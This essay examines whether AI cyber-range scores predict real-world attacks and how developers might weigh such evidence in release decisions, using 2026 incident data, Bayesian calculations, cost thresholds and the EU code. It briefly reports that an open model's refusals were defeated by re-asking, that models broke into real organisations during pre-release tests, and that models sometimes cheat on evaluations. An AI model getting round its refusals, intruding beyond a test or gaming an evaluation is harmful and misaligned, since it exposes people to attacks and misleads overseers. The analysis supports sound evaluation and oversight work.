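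One forecast in the agency's November 2026 annual report is easier to check. According to Martin, the report called it "highly likely" that someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Most of the remaining difficulty is in proving that AI powered the malware. The report's forecast that China and Russia would "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations by 2028 is much harder to score.

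A forecast that anyone can score needs an event, a period, a source and a probability. One might give an 80% chance that Japan's privacy regulator will receive at least 1,000 reports of unauthorised access in each of the first three months of 2027. The Brier score measures the error:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better. Evaluators need to average the scores of many forecasts because one good score may be luck.

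To test whether range scores help predict incidents, evaluators should make two sets of forecasts, one based only on past attacks and one that also uses the scores. If the second set is no more accurate, the scores have added nothing, even if both sets are good. The people who make the forecasts should not also judge the outcomes. Dave Chismon of the NCSC may well be right that AI-enabled attacks have grown, but he filled both roles. He warned in September 2026 that they would probably grow, and two months later he co-wrote the agency's post announcing that they had.

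### Scores and attacks in 2026

In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Five months later, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was still the case when the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November.

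Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the annual report, because attackers might be exploiting about as many systems as before but using AI more often. The agency may also have finished the annual report weeks before publishing it.

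Japan has the clearest numbers. From April to June, its privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month of breaches by unauthorised access, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September and 830 in the first half of October, a rise from about 10 a day to about 52. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but the published figures don't show how many.

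On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been under way since at least October, but it named no victims and gave no count. Earlier that week, CISA had reported "numerous" incidents without separating attempts from break-ins. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI now calls AI "super intelligence" because of a presidential order. A search of FBI records for only "artificial intelligence" could miss these cases.

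Scores jumped in April and attacks rose in the autumn, as we would expect if scores predict attacks with a delay. But this is a single case, and the timing has several other possible explanations.

Incidents may lag behind a new ability because attackers need time to learn about it, build tools and choose victims, and victims need time to notice. But ARTEX was misused within a few weeks of its release, so it is not obvious why misuse of a model should take five months. Delay is a more convincing explanation when combined with limited access, since most criminals could not use Claude Mythos Preview in April.

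The NCSC attributed lower attack costs largely to widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who can buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6 may tolerate a much weaker model.

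AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which would bring them to April's level between August and November. AISI's results don't show that open models had caught up, although the timing seems to fit the rise well. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like February's closed models on short tasks and like those of November 2025 on ranges. Newer open models may have closed the gap by autumn. If they hadn't, attackers were mostly using abilities that existed before April's jump, so the jump did not cause the rise.

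Restrictions on the strongest models may have pushed attackers towards open ones. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but asking again a few times overcame the refusal. If these restrictions explain the pattern, open or resold models should account for a much larger share of attacks than of ordinary work. The NCSC's account is consistent with this but gives no figures.

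Recorded AI attacks could rise because there are more attacks or because more people are looking for them. Once agencies described ARTEX, victims knew what to look for. The FBI listed clues such as the word "artex" in the text a program sends to identify itself to a website. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by running the same search on stored logs from the spring and the autumn. If that search also showed a rise, the rise would not be due to better detection.

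**Coincidence.** Some of Japan's rise in daily breach reports may come from attacks on shared suppliers, since one breach at a cloud company can lead to reports from many customers. A survey covered in Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) found that such breaches were surging. If each attack in September produced one report, each attack in October would have had to produce about five on average to explain the whole rise. That is possible, and the regulator could check by grouping reports that trace back to the same supplier. Companies also report breaches when they discover them, so some of October's reports may concern older attacks.

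AI-assisted attacks have probably increased, since agencies in two countries reported a rise and The Hacker News describes several specific campaigns. The agencies' reports aren't fully independent, because both focus on the same few tools and the agencies presumably share information. The spread of free tools and cheap models explains the increase better than April's jump in scores does. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. CISA likewise saw the same methods used faster and against more targets.

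AISI's test measured whether a model could complete a long attack alone, but attacks seem to have increased in autumn mainly because short, familiar ones became cheaper. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about crediting the range with predicting the rise. The cost per successful attack on a weak network might have predicted it better than the number of steps completed on a hard one.

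The quiet summer was also only weak evidence that the scores were misleading, because anyone who concluded in September that the danger had been exaggerated would have had to change their mind within two months.

### When precautions prevent the predicted harm

People act on high scores, and their actions can prevent the harm the scores predicted. A good test can then look useless in the records, as with the poor drivers who drove less.

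The table uses invented numbers to show how this could reverse the relationship between scores and attacks. In this example, the developer of model C restricts it enough to prevent 95% of attacks.

| Model | Takeovers on the range | Attacks if all were unrestricted | Attacks recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| B | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| C | 90% | 100 | 5 |

Without the restriction, the rank correlation between scores and attacks would be 1, but in the records it is −0.5. An evaluator who ignored the restriction might conclude that the cyber range was misleading and recommend lifting the restriction that kept the number of attacks low.

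Precautions of this kind were common in 2026. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Record reported that the NCSC urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software fixes as AI exposes old flaws. Martin reported that by November the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The British government had also used advanced AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems. Each repair may have removed an opportunity for attackers, but publishing a fix can also alert them to the flaw on systems that have not been updated.

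The same effect may have made CVSS look like a worse predictor than it was. If companies followed official advice and repaired high-scoring flaws first, attackers had less reason to exploit those flaws. Allodi and Massacci's data can't show how large this effect was.

Seeing few incidents is weaker evidence against a dangerous capability when incidents would probably be rare even if the model had it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model can take over ordinary company networks. If it can't, the chance of seeing few incidents in six months is 95%. If it can and anyone may use it, that chance is perhaps 10%, so seeing few incidents should lower our belief from 50% to about 10%. If it can but strict controls keep it from most attackers, the chance of few incidents is 80%, so seeing few should lower our belief only to about 46%.

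Evaluators can still test whether scores predict incidents when safeguards are in place. They can state what they expect with the safeguards and what they expect if the safeguards fail. A leaked model or a reseller of unauthorised access then lets them test the second forecast. Developers can also count blocked attempts, which show whether attackers wanted to use the model but not whether they would have succeeded.

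Comparing targets is also useful. If companies that installed fixes within days had 2 intrusions per thousand and similar companies that took months had 20, installing fixes quickly probably prevented some intrusions. Companies that do so tend to have better security in other ways, so the evaluator should compare companies of similar size, industry and security spending.

Developers and governments can also misuse the argument, because "our precautions worked" explains any absence of harm. To use it fairly, they have to show that the precautions began before the expected attacks and could have stopped attacks of that kind. They should also state in advance what evidence would count against their claim. For example, if open models match the closed models' range score, criminals use them freely for a year and attacks on poorly defended companies still don't rise, then restrictions on the closed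 models cannot explain the lack of attacks.

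## Using the validity evidence in a deployment decision

Much of the evidence on whether a score predicts attacks arrives after the developer has decided to release the model. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Decision-makers can still use incomplete evidence if they work out how much each result should change their estimate of the danger, and how likely the danger must be before a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

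### What current rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has an explicit rule on external validity. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter's lead drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

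The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign to ensure that their full evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it diverges from the real world. This example is weaker than the definition, since AISI's list of what Zero Energy lacked would largely satisfy the example but does not estimate how much each gap changed the result.

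Other parts of the code are more demanding. Developers must elicit at least as much of a model's ability as the attackers in their risk scenario could. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. They can hardly account for past accuracy without a record of forecasts and outcomes. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they have searched early and failed to appoint any.

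Developers can skip the outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. If both models solve every task, the new one meets this condition however much stronger it is. The developer must also know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. When the benchmark is saturated, the decision to skip the evaluation depends entirely on that judgement.

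American guidance is still in progress. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In another report, NIST researchers used statistical models to estimate accuracy beyond a benchmark's own questions, and tried the method on 22 language models. In Kane's terms, the method strengthens generalisation but not extrapolation to real networks. On 24 November NIST published a draft on measuring uplift, with comments open until 22 February, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

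Other official guidance leaves the main question open. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated tests but left out how to interpret the results. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not disclose the document or the metrics at the time (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders could not check how the framework treats external validity.

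### Developers' thresholds

Developers set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger protections. Jackson and colleagues compared these thresholds in January 2026. The table gives some of them in shortened form, along with what remains unknown when a range score is the only evidence.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | What a range score leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, version 2, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Whether the range counts as reasonably hardened |
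| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | What the model could do after taking control |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How many attackers would use the model, and what they could do without it |
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow | How the same person would do with public tools |
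| Magic | Cuts an expert's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | The expert's cost without the model |

All five thresholds concern the world outside the test, so a developer needs an argument about external validity to apply any of them. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on harm, but it doesn't quantify "severe". Jackson and colleagues also found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold.

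OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches the High capability level before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical, the top level, also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adapts these practices to California law and the EU code.

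In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting its framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It is cautious to act whenever a danger cannot be ruled out, but no finite test brings the probability of danger to zero. To apply the rule consistently, a developer has to choose a probability low enough to ignore.

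### How far a result should change the estimate

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model could cause serious harm if released. The developer tests it on a cyber range that dangerous models solve 95% of the time and other models 40% of the time. These numbers are invented. The 40% is high because this range has no defenders, so a model may solve it and still fail against real companies. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model is dangerous:

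after a success: (0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 50%

after a failure: (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 3%

The failure is the more informative result here. Dangerous models almost never fail this range, whereas plenty of harmless ones solve it.

If the evaluators elicit the model poorly, dangerous models might solve the range only 50% of the time and harmless ones 20%. A failure then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only to 21%. A success raises it to 52%, about the same as before, because a dangerous model is still roughly two and a half times as likely to succeed as a harmless one. Poor elicitation therefore mainly weakens claims that a model is safe.

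If the evaluator instead adds defenders to the range, and dangerous models solve it 85% of the time and others only 10%, a success raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 78% and a failure lowers it to 7%. An evaluator should add realistic defences to confirm a danger, but improve elicitation first to rule one out.

A harmless model that solved the range once because nobody was defending it will probably do so again, so repeated runs add less evidence than independent ones would. Treating three successes as independent would raise the probability from 30% to 85%, which overstates the evidence. The evaluator should instead apply Bayes' rule once, to the whole set of runs, using an estimate of how often harmless models produce such a set.

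The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. After one success on the undefended range, someone who started at 10% should move to 21%, and someone who started at 60% should move to 78%. They can therefore disagree about the model even if they agree about the test. Each should publish their starting probability and the reasons for it, such as results from similar models or field tests.

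Nobody has measured the 95% and 40% for a real range. Estimating them would require a group of models whose real-world danger is already known, which is the evidence in shortest supply. For now, an evaluator has to try several plausible pairs of values. If the decision is the same for all of them, the uncertainty does not affect it.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Suppose that withholding the model costs society $20 million in lost benefits, mainly because defenders find flaws later, and that releasing a dangerous model causes $200 million of damage. Wrongful delay then wastes $20 million, and wrongful release costs ten times as much. Withholding pays when the expected damage exceeds the lost benefits:

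lowest probability at which withholding pays = benefits lost ÷ harm prevented = 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

The developer should withhold the model after a success (50%) or after a failure with poor elicitation (21%). It should release the model after a failure with good elicitation (3%), so the decision after a failure depends on how hard the evaluators tried.

The calculation also gives a value for the test. Without a test, the developer would withhold the model because 30% is above the threshold, and withholding it would cost $20 million. With the well-elicited test, the developer would withhold the model if it succeeded and release it if it failed, at an average cost of about $14.3 million, including the damage from missed dangers. The well-elicited test is therefore worth up to $5.7 million. The poorly elicited test is worth nothing for this decision because the developer would withhold the model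 whatever the result.

The threshold depends on the harm that withholding the model prevents, which may be much less than the harm attackers cause. If criminals could do three-quarters of the damage with an open-weight model anyway, withholding would prevent only $50 million and the threshold would rise to 40%. Rare disasters lower the threshold. If one dangerous model in a hundred caused $20 billion of damage instead of $200 million, the average harm would nearly double and the threshold would fall to 5%.

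The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. A developer that lost the full $20 million by waiting but expected to pay for only $25 million of the damage would set its threshold at 80% and release the model even after a success. This is a reason to involve people outside the company in the decision. The EU code avoids part of the problem because developers who sign it may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, however large the benefits. But those developers also write the criteria for acceptable risk.

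### Estimating the loss from benchmark scores

The $200 million in the example is invented, but Murray and colleagues have tried to estimate such figures. For each of their nine scenarios, they used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the yearly loss with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how each factor in the loss would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark built from flaws in real software.

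Human experts estimated the values for one scenario, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again (a Delphi study). Language models provided the estimates for the other scenarios. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew many random values from the estimates and combined them into a range of possible losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI models raised the expected loss, and models able to solve every benchmark task raised it further. The simulated experts estimated similar chances of success to the human experts, but usually predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for strong models. Nobody knows the true values, so these ranges could be too narrow.

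How an analyst combines expert estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose the yearly loss without AI is $10 million, and three experts think a model would multiply the number of attackers by 1.1, 1.5 and 5. If nothing else changes, the mean estimate implies an extra $15 million a year and the median an extra $5 million. The analyst should report both, because most of the difference comes from one expert's estimate.

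The main objection to these risk models is that they do not supply the missing evidence on external validity. Experts use their judgement to estimate what puzzle scores imply about real attacks, and the simulation converts those estimates into a dollar figure. The risk models are also weakest for the newest AI, because once an AI model solves the whole benchmark, a stronger one gets the same estimated loss, and because the experts disagreed more on harder tasks.

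Murray and colleagues reply that a developer who relies only on capability thresholds cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Published numbers also let experts find exactly where they disagree. Both points justify building such models, but not releasing an AI system because its estimated loss falls just under a limit. For now, the models are most useful for choosing which assumption to test next. If the result depends mostly on how likely attacks on small companies are to succeed, a field test at such companies would be more useful than another survey of experts.

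Jackson and colleagues propose organising the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. The range calculation above is a two-factor example, with danger and test result. A fuller network might add attackers' access to the model, the defenders' response and the losses. Analysts could revise one factor when new evidence arrived and see the effect on the rest. But a network, like a selection diagram, leaves out any factor that its builders didn't consider.

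### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Engineers face a similar problem when they use a computer simulation in place of a physical test. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) addressed it for medical devices in its 2018 standard V&V 40 (for "verification and validation"). Engineers state the question and the simulation's role in answering it. They then rate how much the simulation will influence the decision, compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher these two ratings, the stronger the evidence must be that the simulation matches reality.

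The table applies this rule to three uses of a cyber range.

| Use of the result | Influence on the decision | Harm from a wrong decision | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising companies to install updates sooner | Low, since the advice is sound anyway | Low | A check of the logs for cheating |
| Choosing how strict a model's safeguards should be | Medium | Medium | Several ranges and strong elicitation as well |
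| Releasing a model without cyber safeguards because it failed | High | High | Defended ranges, field tests and a repeat by outsiders as well |

Under the rule, AISI's results on Zero Energy can justify a review of a company's risks but not a precise forecast of break-ins. The rule also stops an evaluator from demanding field tests for every minor decision. The EU code has a similar principle, that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

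A developer could abuse the rule by making the range look less influential than it is, for example by citing three puzzle benchmarks alongside it. None of the four tests includes a working security team, so all of them could mislead in the same way. Other evidence lowers the range's influence only if it would probably have come out differently had the range been wrong. The standard also comes from a field where the objects tested, such as bone implants, behave the same way from year to year. Attackers and defenders adapt, so evidence about a cyber range needs an expiry date.

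### Choosing how to release the model

Developers have options besides withholding a model or releasing it. The safeguards listed in the EU code include staged access, in which a developer starts with vetted users and widens access as monitoring results come in. The table compares four choices, again with invented costs in millions of dollars. The last three columns show the sum of lost benefits and expected harm at each probability that the model is dangerous.

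| Choice | Harm if the model is dangerous | Benefits lost | Total at 3% | Total at 21% | Total at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged access | 30 | 8 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 23 |
| Release with safeguards | 70 | 2 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 37 |
| Release and monitor | 160 | 0 | 4.8 | 33.6 | 80 |

With these costs, release and monitor is the best choice when the probability is below about 2%, release with safeguards from there to 15%, staged access from 15% to 40%, and withholding above 40%. A developer who is unsure whether the probability is 20% or 35% can therefore choose staged access without settling which is right.

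Withholding a model does not remove all the risk, although for simplicity the table assumes it does. Someone could steal the model, and models have broken into real organisations during pre-release tests.

Staged access is attractive when the evidence on transfer is weak, because the developer can use the delay to collect more evidence. Approved companies could run the model against their own networks and report how often it took control, how far it got and when their staff noticed. Those results would be direct evidence of whether performance on the range carries over to real networks. A lack of misuse during this period would be much weaker evidence about the risk of wider release, because vetted companies are not the people the developer is worried about.

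If a model is to be released with safeguards, the main question is how well they withstand attack. The EU code requires developers to test the safeguards under attack and to report the risk both with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully elicited. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies did this for biological risks in 2025, adding safeguards to new models when tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Relying on safeguards is reasonable if the evidence that they work is stronger than the evidence that the model is harmless.

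Releasing a model and monitoring its use depends on noticing harm early and being able to stop it. Both are doubtful for cyberattacks, since investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. The developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so it needs most of the evidence before releasing one.

### What to report

A reader can check a deployment decision only if the developer publishes the steps between the score and the decision. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%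 in about half the cases. The audit covered benchmarks in general, so reports on cyber ranges may be better or worse.

The EU code requires much more in the confidential reports that developers send to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Developers must give all relevant results, explain how they elicited the model, justify the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, they must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to find faults reliably. If a model cheated in 8% of runs, five samples would have only a 34% chance of including a case of cheating, and it would take 36 to raise that chance to 95%.

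For a cyber range, the report should also cover the links that this kind of documentation can miss:

- the claim, with the attackers, companies and period it concerns
- each known difference between the range and those companies, with its likely direction and size
- how often the evaluators think dangerous and harmless models would get the observed result
- the probability of danger before and after the test
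- the costs behind the decision, who bears them and the probability at which the choice would change

Some items on this list will be rough guesses. Writing them down lets critics replace any guess they doubt and see whether the decision changes. A developer may have to keep attack details private, but it can publish most of the list without helping an attacker.

### When to test again

The developer should choose the events that would reopen the decision before releasing the model, when it has less reason to explain them away.

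| Event | Why the old decision may no longer hold | First step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new version, better tools or a larger token budget | The model may be stronger than the one tested | Repeat the range with the new set-up |
| Someone gets round the safeguards | More attackers can use the model's full ability | Repeat the tests of the safeguards |
| Companies change their defences | The range may no longer resemble them | Compare its settings with current data |
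| A field test or incident contradicts the forecast | The extrapolation may be wrong | Find the stage of the attack where they differ |
| A comparable open-weight model appears | Restriction prevents less harm | Recalculate the threshold |

The last event requires no new test, since it changes the value of restricting the model and not the model's ability.

The EU code has similar triggers. A developer must update its report if events materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations, if the model gains tools or computing power that materially change what it can do, or if a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Six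 months is longer than AISI's estimated doubling time for models' time horizons on cyber tasks.

Incident reports have shorter deadlines. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It is hard to establish that an attack used AI, so these reporting periods may start long after the attack.

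A developer can also calculate how strong new evidence must be to change its decision. In the example, the model failed the range despite good elicitation, which left a 3% chance that it was dangerous. Release with safeguards had the lowest expected loss until that chance reached 15%. To raise it that far, new evidence would have to be about five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. A confirmed takeover of a well-defended company by the model acting alone would probably be strong enough. A later success on the same undefended range would be too weak, because a dangerous model is only 2.4 times as likely as a harmless one to solve it.
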